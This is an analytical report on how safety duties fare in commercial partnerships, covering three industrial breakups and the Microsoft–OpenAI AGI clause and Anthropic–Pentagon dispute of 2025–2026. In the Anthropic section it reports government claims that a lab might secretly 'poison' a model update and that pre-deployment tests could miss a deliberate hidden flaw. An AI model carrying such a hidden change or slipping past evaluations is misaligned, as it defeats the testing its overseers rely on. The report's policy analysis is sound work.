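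The largest gap in these studies is that none measures how many people the partners' products harmed. They measure control rights, drug approvals, trust and survival. Drug approval is the closest to a measure of safety, since a regulator reviews the safety evidence before approving a drug. But a drug can also fail to win approval because it doesn't work or because its owner runs out of money. These studies don't establish that a lab with more control makes safer models.

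### Predictions for AI partnerships

The findings are still precise enough to support predictions that could prove wrong. The one-year and three-year limits below are judgements made so that the predictions can be tested, and do not come from the studies. "Moderate" means a fairly large sample supports the general pattern in another industry. No prediction has strong support, because nobody has tested these patterns on AI safety duties.

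| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs with less than a year's cash at signing will keep fewer rights over release, modification and withdrawal than labs with more. | Both groups keep about the same number. | Lerner and Merges | Moderate for control in general; untested for safety rights |
| If a lab signs when investors' money is scarce and its funding then improves sharply, the partners will renegotiate control within three years. | Such deals change no more often than others. | Lerner and colleagues | Moderate |
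| Deals to fund unspecified future models will more often give the funder both an unconditional exit and lasting rights to the technology than deals for a named model. | The combination is equally common in both. | Lerner and Malmendier | Moderate, but the difference may be small |
| After a serious dispute, partners whose contract requires regular reports and prompt notice will be more likely to continue than partners who rely mainly on confidentiality, exit and lawsuit clauses. | The type of clause makes no difference. | Malhotra and Lumineau | Weak to moderate; one sample of 102 disputes |
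| Partners that start selling rival models to the same customers will end or narrow their deal sooner than partners that do not. | Rivals stay together just as long. | Kogut; *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* | Weak to moderate; based on joint ventures, which few AI partnerships are |

Company announcements and securities filings may be enough to test the predictions about renegotiation and rivalry. Testing the other three requires contract terms that are mostly secret, and a clause that seems to be missing from a published contract may have been redacted.

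## Three partnerships that broke up over safety

Studies of alliances record how often partners separate, but not what happens to the people using the product at the time. Three breakups in other industries left enough public evidence to trace what happened to those people: the carmaker Ford and the tyre maker Firestone, the electric carmaker Tesla and its camera supplier Mobileye, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the blood-testing company Theranos. The evidence is uneven, since a regulator cut tyres open in the first case, while in the second we rely heavily on the two companies' accusations against each other.

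### Ford and Firestone

Firestone made tyres for the Explorer, Ford's best-selling SUV. Ford chose the recommended tyre pressure of 26 pounds per square inch, and Firestone accepted it. Under US law, a carmaker must normally recall a car for a fault in any part it came with, even if a supplier caused the fault. Tyres are the one exception, and the tyre maker alone has to recall them, according to *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Firestone also provided the tyre warranty, so Ford had little reason to collect data on tyre failures, even though it dealt with the drivers.

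In October 1993 Firestone received its first US claim over a crash in which the tread and outer steel belt had peeled off a tyre. Ford began to get similar complaints from Saudi Arabia and nearby countries in July 1997. Engineers from both companies travelled there in 1999, and Firestone blamed low pressure, bad repairs and long wear. Ford eventually replaced the tyres for free in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America. Ford did not tell NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, until the summer of 2000, and no US rule required it to.

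Ford asked Firestone whether American drivers had the same problem. In March 1999 Firestone replied with figures on the tyres customers had returned, and called the return rate "extremely low". Ford then collected 243 tyres in four hot southwestern cities. Firestone's staff inspected them by eye, but the companies had only seven of them cut open. Six of those had begun to separate inside. Firestone still told Ford in April 2000 that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies". Ford was about to close its investigation when NHTSA opened one in May. Both companies had access to the evidence and neither acted on it, so a joint review does little good if nobody involved wants to find a fault.

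A clearer signal was in Firestone's claims data, its file of property damage claims, injury claims and lawsuits. John Lampe, then a Firestone executive vice president, testified in September 2000 that the company had never used claims to judge how its tyres performed. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Ford had not asked for the data until that June or July, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-1141*. Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, told the same committee that Ford had "virtually pried the claims data from Firestone's hands", in a statement published by Just Auto. He also said that Firestone executives had admitted seeing patterns in the claims as early as 1998. His one regret was that "we did not ask Firestone the right questions sooner". The two accounts conflict on what Firestone knew, but both indicate that Ford didn't know because it hadn't asked sooner.

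NHTSA had even less evidence. By the end of 1999 it had 46 reports for 47 million tyres, and had seen no pattern in 21 claims that the insurer State Farm sent it in 1998. Complaints multiplied after a Houston television station ran a story in February 2000. On 9 August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

The recall left out many similar tyres from other Firestone plants. On 11 May 2001 Ford received newer claims data that showed failures of these tyres rising, Nasser later said in a statement carried by Just Auto. On 21 May Lampe, by then Firestone's chief executive, met Ford's researchers in Nashville. When they could not agree on the cause, Lampe ended the companies' 95-year relationship, The Washington Times (2001) reported. In the letter to Nasser, Lampe (2001) blamed the Explorer for "significant safety issues" and accused Ford of refusing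 to share information about it. Each company had now accused the other of withholding data. The next day Ford announced that it would replace about 13 million more tyres, at a cost of $3 billion. Firestone may have wanted to make its case before that announcement.

NHTSA's findings that October mostly supported Ford. In the mid-1990s Ford had fitted Explorers with Firestone and Goodyear tyres, about 2.4 million of each, at the same recommended pressure. The Firestone tyres led to 486 claims of tread separation and the Goodyear tyres to one. If the Explorer had been the main cause of the separations, the Goodyear tyres should have failed often too. Firestone also argued that drivers were more likely to lose control of an Explorer once the tread came off. NHTSA found that claims involved a crash about as often for Explorers as for other SUVs, though few of the tyres were on other SUVs. In 2002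 it denied Firestone's request for a formal investigation of the Explorer.

Ford's choices still affected the risk. The same tyres failed less often on the Ranger pickup, which was lighter and had a higher recommended pressure. But Firestone had known about the Explorer's recommended pressure from the start, and NHTSA concluded that if the company had any doubts, it "should have revised the tires' design accordingly". A lab could face the same criticism if its model failed mainly in one integrator's product and the integrator had told the lab beforehand how it would use the model.

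Safety work continued after the breakup, though the two companies barely cooperated. Firestone agreed to replace the tyres that NHTSA had found defective, though it disputed the finding, according to Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA says Firestone tire replacement program satisfies its concerns*. Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA opens investigation into one size of Continental's General Ameri*550AS* reported that a congressional committee chairman gave NHTSA claims data on 11 types of tyre that Ford was using as replacements, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into one of them. Firestone honoured its existing contracts, so it made its last shipment to Ford in the US and Canada on 31 March 2003, nearly two years after Lampe's letter. In 2005 it paid Ford $240 million to settle their dispute. By then regulators had linked the tyres to about 270 deaths in the United States, according to Fox News.

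### The early-warning law

Congress responded in October 2000, before the partnership ended, by passing the TREAD Act, which increased the penalties for hiding defects and told NHTSA to collect warning signs from manufacturers routinely. The resulting rules, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*, require makers of vehicles and equipment to file early-warning data every quarter, send copies of their defect notices every month, and report a foreign recall or safety campaign within five days of deciding on it. Under these rules Ford would have had to report its tyre replacements in Saudi Arabia, and NHTSA would have received information on claims without Ford having to ask Firestone for it.

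The law depends on somebody reading the reports. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *The Implementation of the TREAD Act* (2002), Representative John Dingell said NHTSA had been "awash in information" about the tyres before the Act and had filed it away. The Transportation Department's inspector general had also just criticised the agency for an "unstructured approach" to analysing data, though Dingell's criticism seems harsh given how few complaints NHTSA had received by 1999. The state offices that receive AI incident reports could also struggle to analyse them, particularly if labs report more than the law requires to be safe.

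### Tesla and Mobileye

Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the chip and software that recognised vehicles and lane markings for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla combined the chip and software with its own controls and decided how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Mobileye's role was therefore much like a lab's, and Tesla's much like an integrator's.

Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) describes a securities filing in which Mobileye said that it had raised safety concerns with Tesla from May 2015 and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised a hands-on system. Tesla launched Autopilot that October, and drivers could let go of the wheel for minutes at a time. Tesla called Mobileye's account inaccurate, according to Krisher's *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* (2016).

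Neither company has published the messages. The filing is better evidence than a press statement, but Mobileye filed it sixteen months after the first alleged warning, during a public quarrel. If the account is true, Mobileye kept supplying Tesla for months after the product it had objected to went on sale. Either its contract gave it no practical way to stop hands-free driving, or it preferred to keep Tesla as a customer.

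In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when the car hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla held most of the relevant data. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not regulate carmakers, needed Tesla's help to read the car's records. The records showed that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Mobileye knew what its cameras could not recognise, but it probably knew much less than Tesla about how drivers behaved.

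Mobileye announced the break in July. The companies gave different reasons, and Tesla's own explanation changed. Tesla first said, that same month, that Mobileye could not keep up with Tesla's product changes. In September Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chairman, said the company's reputation would suffer if people associated it with "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", according to Fortune (2016). Tesla replied that Mobileye had begun disparaging Autopilot only after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system, Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016) reported. Mobileye denied this, but its statement did not address some of Tesla's most serious allegations, Electrek (2016) noted.

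Both explanations could be right. A supplier that expects years of sales has a reason to tolerate a use it considers risky. Once it learns that its customer is building a replacement, it has less to lose by objecting in public. Mobileye's concern could have been sincere in 2015 even if it led to a break only when the business was ending anyway.

The official findings partly support Mobileye on safety, whatever its motives. In 2017 the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had let the car driver go too long without paying attention. NHTSA had closed its own investigation that January without finding a defect.

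Mobileye promised to keep supporting the cars already on the road. In September 2016, Tesla tightened its rules so that drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could not use Autopilot again until they had parked. In October it began building cars with its own vision system. Tesla said these cars temporarily lacked some safety features that the older ones had, including automatic emergency braking. An integrator that hurriedly replaces one lab's model with another's could also lose some protections temporarily if it has to rebuild and retest its filters.

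### Walgreens and Theranos

Theranos said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Walgreens provided the shops and customers, while Theranos did the testing and was responsible for its accuracy.

Walgreens could verify very little about Theranos's tests before it offered them. In *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, describes how a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens asked in 2010 to see the company's lab and to compare its results with Stanford Hospital's. Theranos refused both. Some Walgreens executives wanted to go ahead anyway because they feared losing the deal to their rival CVS. The first Theranos centre in a Walgreens opened in 2013. Walgreens had the right to refuse to launch, but it went ahead without the comparison it needed to make that decision.

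In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about the accuracy of Theranos's tests. Theranos was then operating in 41 Walgreens shops, 40 of them in Arizona. In January 2016 federal inspectors concluded that problems at its California lab put patients in immediate jeopardy. Walgreens later said in a complaint that it had repeatedly asked Theranos for assurances and that Theranos had dodged many of these requests. Theranos then accused Walgreens of breaching their contract by failing to open more centres, according to Drug Store News. A contract that commits a partner to expansion should therefore let it pause while it investigates a safety problem.

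Theranos held the test records, so Walgreens could not count the errors itself. According to *Theranos Allegedly Voided 31,000 Test Reports Provided to Walgreens Customers* (Keown, 2016), Walgreens alleged in its complaint that Theranos eventually voided 31,000 reports to Walgreens customers, or 11.3% of the total. These are a plaintiff's figures, but Theranos had by then admitted to voiding many results.

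Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016, which closed the 40 remaining centres. In November it sued for $140 million, claiming that Theranos had misled it about the "state of its technology", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Walgreens is suing Theranos for breach of contract*. KFF Health News' *Breakup Gets Uglier* (2016) reports that Theranos called the accusations "unfounded". Conditt's *Walgreens Sues Theranos for a Reported $140 Million* (2016) explains that the public could not read the complaint at first because the companies had signed non-disclosure agreements dating to April 2010. Patients who wanted to know whether to repeat a test had to wait a week for a redacted version. The companies settled in 2017, reportedly for less than $30 million.

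Theranos closed its labs in late 2016 and dissolved in 2018. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Patients' civil claims continued after the company dissolved, and in 2023 Walgreens agreed to pay $44 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Walgreens had known less about the tests than Theranos had, but it paid because Theranos had no money left.

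### What recurs and what differs

| | Ford and Firestone | Tesla and Mobileye | Walgreens and Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of duties | Firestone made and had to recall the tyres; Ford chose the pressure | Mobileye supplied the vision system; Tesla set the rules for drivers | Theranos ran the tests; Walgreens offered them to customers |
| First warnings | US claim in 1993; Saudi complaints in 1997 | Mobileye's objections from May 2015, which Tesla disputes | Refusal of a comparison in 2010; press and inspectors from 2015 |
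| Who held the main data | Firestone | Tesla | Theranos |
| Who ended it | Firestone, in May 2001 | Mobileye, in July 2016 | Walgreens, in June 2016 |
| Rival explanations | Defective tyres, or an unstable vehicle | Unsafe use, or a commercial quarrel | Misleading claims about the technology, or Walgreens' failure to expand |
| Safety work afterwards | Both companies replaced tyres; Congress had already changed the law | Tesla tightened its rules, but its new cars briefly lacked some features | Theranos closed its labs; Walgreens compensated patients |

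In each case one company held the data the other needed to judge the danger. The partner without the data learned the truth late, from a regulator, a crash or a newspaper. Ford and Walgreens both asked questions and accepted incomplete answers for months or years. A contract can give a partner the right to raw claims or incident records, so it does not have to guess which summary to ask for.

The companies also argued in public about the cause, and each side's explanation would have shifted the cost or the embarrassment to the other. By then, fear of lawsuits gave them less reason to be frank. Only in the tyre dispute were the rival explanations tested thoroughly, because NHTSA had hundreds of tyres examined and could compare them with a second brand. An AI regulator could run a similar test by trying the same integrator's product on two labs' models.

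None of the breakups ended the companies' responsibilities to users. Drivers still had the tyres and cameras on their cars, and patients had already made medical decisions based on their test results. AI partners should therefore agree in advance who will fix the versions still in use after a split, who will keep the logs and who will warn customers.

The cases differ in what a better contract could have achieved. The problems with Firestone's tyres and Autopilot's rules both had known remedies, so sharing data earlier might have saved lives without ending either partnership. Theranos could not do what it had promised, so the best thing a partner could have done was leave in 2010. The cases also differ in who complained. Mobileye was a supplier objecting to how its customer used a component, Ford was a customer objecting to the component itself, and Walgreens objected to a service it could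 not inspect. Contracts should therefore require both suppliers and customers to share information.

### The partnerships that are missing

These cases attracted attention because they ended badly. Partners that find a fault, fix it and carry on rarely produce hearings or lawsuits, so these three breakups alone cannot show what causes breakups. Suppose 100 partnerships each discover a serious fault, one side holds most of the data in 80 of them, and ten of the 100 break up. If the imbalance in data makes no difference, it will still appear in about eight of the ten breakups and 72 of the 90 surviving partnerships. Someone who studied only the breakups could easily blame the imbalance for them.

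Tyre recalls give some idea of how many surviving partnerships are missing from these examples. According to NHTSA, other manufacturers had carried out 38 recalls over tread separation since 1985, and hardly any became famous. Some of the tyres were probably sold only in shops, so the recalls do not represent 38 surviving partnerships.

GM and LG's partnership survived the Chevrolet Bolt recall even though the companies had duties to car owners, as in the other cases, so such duties do not by themselves drive partners apart. Unlike the other pairs, GM and LG agreed on a physical cause and had a joint business to protect. GM could recover nearly all of its expected cost, while Ford's settlement came to only 8% of the $3 billion it had planned to spend. This one case cannot prove that agreeing on the cause saved the partnership, since partners who want to stay together may also find it easier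 to agree.

Even the Ford breakup was partial. Ford's units outside the United States kept using some tyres from Bridgestone, Firestone's parent company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bridgestone, Ford Settle Tire Dispute*. Ford evidently did not conclude from the Explorer dispute that everything Bridgestone made was unsafe, and the two companies could still do business where they had less to blame each other for.

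## AI partnerships under strain, 2019 to 2026

The two best-documented partnership disputes in AI both concerned limits that a lab had put in its contract. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft was supposed to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), but between 2019 and 2026 the companies renegotiated that limit until little of it was left. Anthropic barred the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, from using Claude for two purposes. The Department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the Department broke with the company within days.

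### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI built such a system, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the lab's technology, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

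The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was meant to keep AGI out of the control of a profit-seeking investor. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the lab had reached AGI and could then decide how to use it. As in Aghion and Bolton's model of a founder and an investor, control shifted when a particular event happened. The clause did not require a safety test or specify what OpenAI should do with AGI. It would have protected the public only if OpenAI's board made better decisions than Microsoft.

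### Why nobody could verify it

To rule on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a judge would have had to decide which work is economically valuable, how well people do it, and how much supervision a system can need and still be "highly autonomous". Microsoft and OpenAI could have studied the same model and disagreed in good faith about whether it was AGI.

According to a December 2024 report in The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This financial test required a forecast, because it depended on the ability to earn those profits rather than on profits already earned. It also had little to do with danger. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but earned nothing would fail the test, while a large number of reliable customer-service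 bots might pass it.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A panel is a sensible way to settle a question that a court can't judge, but this one would only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. It protected Microsoft against a premature claim but did nothing for the public if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it.

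### From safeguard to bargaining tool

OpenAI could use the clause to negotiate because it was vague and could cost Microsoft a lot of money. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI executives had come to see it as a way to get a better contract. As an invented example, suppose the licence is worth $100 billion to Microsoft and a declaration of AGI has a 20% chance of surviving a lawsuit. A declaration would then cost Microsoft $20 billion on average, so Microsoft should be willing to give up other terms worth almost that much to remove the threat. If a panel cuts the chance to 5%, the threat is worth only $5 billion, and both amounts are the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

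The October 2025 agreement looks like the result of such a negotiation, although the companies did not disclose which concessions were traded for which. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for reorganising as a public benefit corporation, and the freedom to buy computing elsewhere without first offering Microsoft the business. Microsoft got a stake of roughly 27%, OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and permission to pursue AGI alone or with others. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, now including post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails".

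| Version | What AGI would change | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The licence covers only "pre-AGI" technology | Charter definition; OpenAI's board decides |
| 2023, as reported | Microsoft loses its rights | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Microsoft keeps models and products but loses exclusivity; OpenAI's revenue-share duty ends | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it |
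| February 2026 | Same as October | Same as October |
| April 2026 | Nothing that the companies have announced | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Its rights to the weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning the models did not have that limit. From October 2025, OpenAI could no longer use a declaration of AGI to take its most powerful models away from Microsoft, so the clause had lost most of its protective purpose six months before commentators declared it over.

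### What the April terms leave open

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to make Amazon's cloud business the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. On 27 February Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

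Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

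That reading is sound on money and exclusivity, since a declaration of AGI no longer affects either. It is less certain on the research rights. OpenAI did not mention them in April, so the expert panel may still have a role in ending them.

OpenAI did not mention the safety guardrails either, though the companies may have kept them. The announcement listed five changes and continuing terms, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not alter. But the companies described the new agreement as simpler, and a vague promise is easy to cut. Even if the guardrails survive, neither company has publicly explained what they are or who decides whether they are "appropriate". The companies may also have changed the private terms since April.

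The AGI clause had become a nuisance to both Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft could not plan around a licence that might end unpredictably, and investors in OpenAI could not tell how long the lab would have to share its revenue. The end of the clause is therefore not evidence that either company thinks AGI is near or far away. It also does not show that Microsoft treats advanced models less carefully than before, because the clause never governed how Microsoft used the models it had.

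A replacement clause that served safety would depend on something testers can measure. The partners could agree that once a model exceeded a set score on a test of, for example, how much it helps novices with biological weapons, Microsoft would have to guard the weights more strictly and let OpenAI withdraw the model. OpenAI would gain less from triggering this clause falsely, because Microsoft would keep its licence.

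The April terms also complicate OpenAI's safety work. Its models are now on Amazon's Bedrock too, so a second cloud company controls the withdrawal of models for some customers. Microsoft and OpenAI still cannot easily leave their partnership, however. By early 2026 Microsoft had $625 billion of outstanding cloud orders, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of them, or about $281 billion.

### Anthropic's two limits

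US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin separated disputed from undisputed facts.

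Anthropic's policy for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract enforced these limits. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but the system could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Anthropic therefore had no direct way to find out whether the Department was complying with the limits.

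In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide if the Pentagon's plans changed than about any planned operation.

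On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

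OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A lab that keeps its own model out of a use it considers unsafe can't prevent that use if the customer can switch to a rival.

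### Palantir's part

Palantir builds data and planning software for the military and has offered Claude inside that software since late 2024. This made it an integrator between Anthropic and the military, and it appears to have been the channel through which the two came to distrust each other.

In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, even though their terms with the Department's prime contractor clearly permitted it. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had raised the question with a software vendor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the appeal court's record identify the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it quotes the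 court's opinion at length.

Michael wrote that the comment "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin found nothing in the Department's record showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use. What Palantir passed on and how it described the conversation are not public.

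A lab that cannot see prompts has few ways to learn how customers use its model, and the obvious one is to ask the integrator. If the integrator's customer treats the question as a threat, labs will ask fewer questions. Regular reports would have been less provocative. Palantir could have told Anthropic each quarter what kinds of tasks Claude performed, without operational details, and Anthropic could have raised doubts about reliability in a dedicated meeting.

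### The case for each side

The Department argued that elected officials and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander in battle could hardly wait for that call. Anthropic also trains every new version of Claude, and the military cannot use an old version indefinitely. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration.

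Anthropic replied that it knew its model's failure modes and was not second-guessing military decisions. The two limits had applied from the start, including when the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Once the Department deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The company had also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

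On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, which was the Department's most alarming claim. By 24 March he had dropped it and wrote only about updates, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version. The Department and outside cloud companies test each version before use, though research on hidden flaws in models suggests that these tests could miss a deliberate change. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining objection was its distrust of Anthropic.

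The Department had good reason to want a supplier that accepted its terms, and Judge Lin noted that it was free to choose one. Choosing another supplier would have settled the disagreement, though with some delay. It is much harder to justify forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

### How the other partners responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped them from hosting Claude and from supplying the computing Anthropic needs to train it. The order therefore threatened the whole company, not just its defence revenue. Judge Lin suspended the order on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, and later found that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a boycott.

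The cloud companies kept selling Claude to their other customers, and all three offered Fable 5 in June. Four technology trade associations, whose members include the large cloud companies, also filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeal, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. With a joint brief, no company has to confront a major customer alone.

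Smaller partners were quicker to leave. Before the injunction, defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began reviewing their reliance on Anthropic, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence. More than 100 enterprise customers told Anthropic they had doubts. An integrator that reaches a model through an API can switch fairly cheaply, unlike a cloud partner with billions invested in the lab.

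### Where the litigation stands

Because the Department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. The outcomes conflict in practice, although they do not quite contradict each other legally.

Judge Lin ruled on the first designation on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

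On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition does not require bad motives and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. On updates, the judges wrote that the Department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

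Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the military's terms or risk being designated a supply-chain risk. On the majority's reading, any lab that refuses an important military term could find it hard to show that it is not such a risk, because every lab shapes its model's behaviour through training.

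On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors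 in its October prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

### Testing the predictions

The research on business alliances led to five predictions about AI partnerships. The table checks them against these two disputes and the 2026 dispute over how long Anthropic and its cloud partners keep Fable 5 prompts. "Fitting" means only that events went in the predicted direction. Most of the predictions compare groups of deals, so a single case cannot confirm them.

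| Prediction | Microsoft and OpenAI | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Fable 5 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs short of cash keep fewer rights over their models | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Partners renegotiate a deal from lean times within three years if the lab's funding improves | Fitting, if early 2023 was a lean time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Funders of unspecified future models get both free exit and lasting rights | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
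| Partners with regular reports and prompt notice are likelier to survive a dispute | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Partners that start selling rival models end or narrow their deal sooner | Fitting | Undecidable | Not fitting so far |

Twelve of the fifteen results are undecidable, some because the contracts are secret and others because the prediction's conditions did not arise. Testing the first prediction, for instance, requires a list of each lab's rights and its cash at signing. OpenAI kept the AGI limit in 2019 although it badly needed money, which counts slightly against the prediction. Anthropic's case counts slightly in favour. It imposed its retention rule on much larger cloud companies in 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had about $131 billion on hand by October.

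Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their January 2023 agreement in October 2025, just inside the three-year limit, after OpenAI had raised far more money from others. Investors were cautious about technology companies in early 2023 but already keen on AI, so it is debatable whether money was scarce. OpenAI's reorganisation gave the partners a separate reason to renegotiate.

The third prediction is half confirmed for Microsoft, which financed models that nobody had yet designed and has rights to them through 2032, but whose rights to leave the partnership are not public. Palantir's reporting obligations to Anthropic are not public either. Their one known exchange about the Maduro operation seems to have been informal, which fits the fourth prediction for a partnership that failed, but the contract may have required reports that nobody has disclosed.

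The two cloud companies handled rivalry differently. Microsoft began selling xAI's and Anthropic's models in 2025, and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology ended the following April. OpenAI wanted more clouds for its own reasons, so rivalry may not have been the main reason exclusivity ended. Amazon's cloud business began selling OpenAI's models in 2026 and still expanded its partnership with Anthropic that December. Only a few months have passed, and Amazon's large stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to stay that the prediction does not account for.

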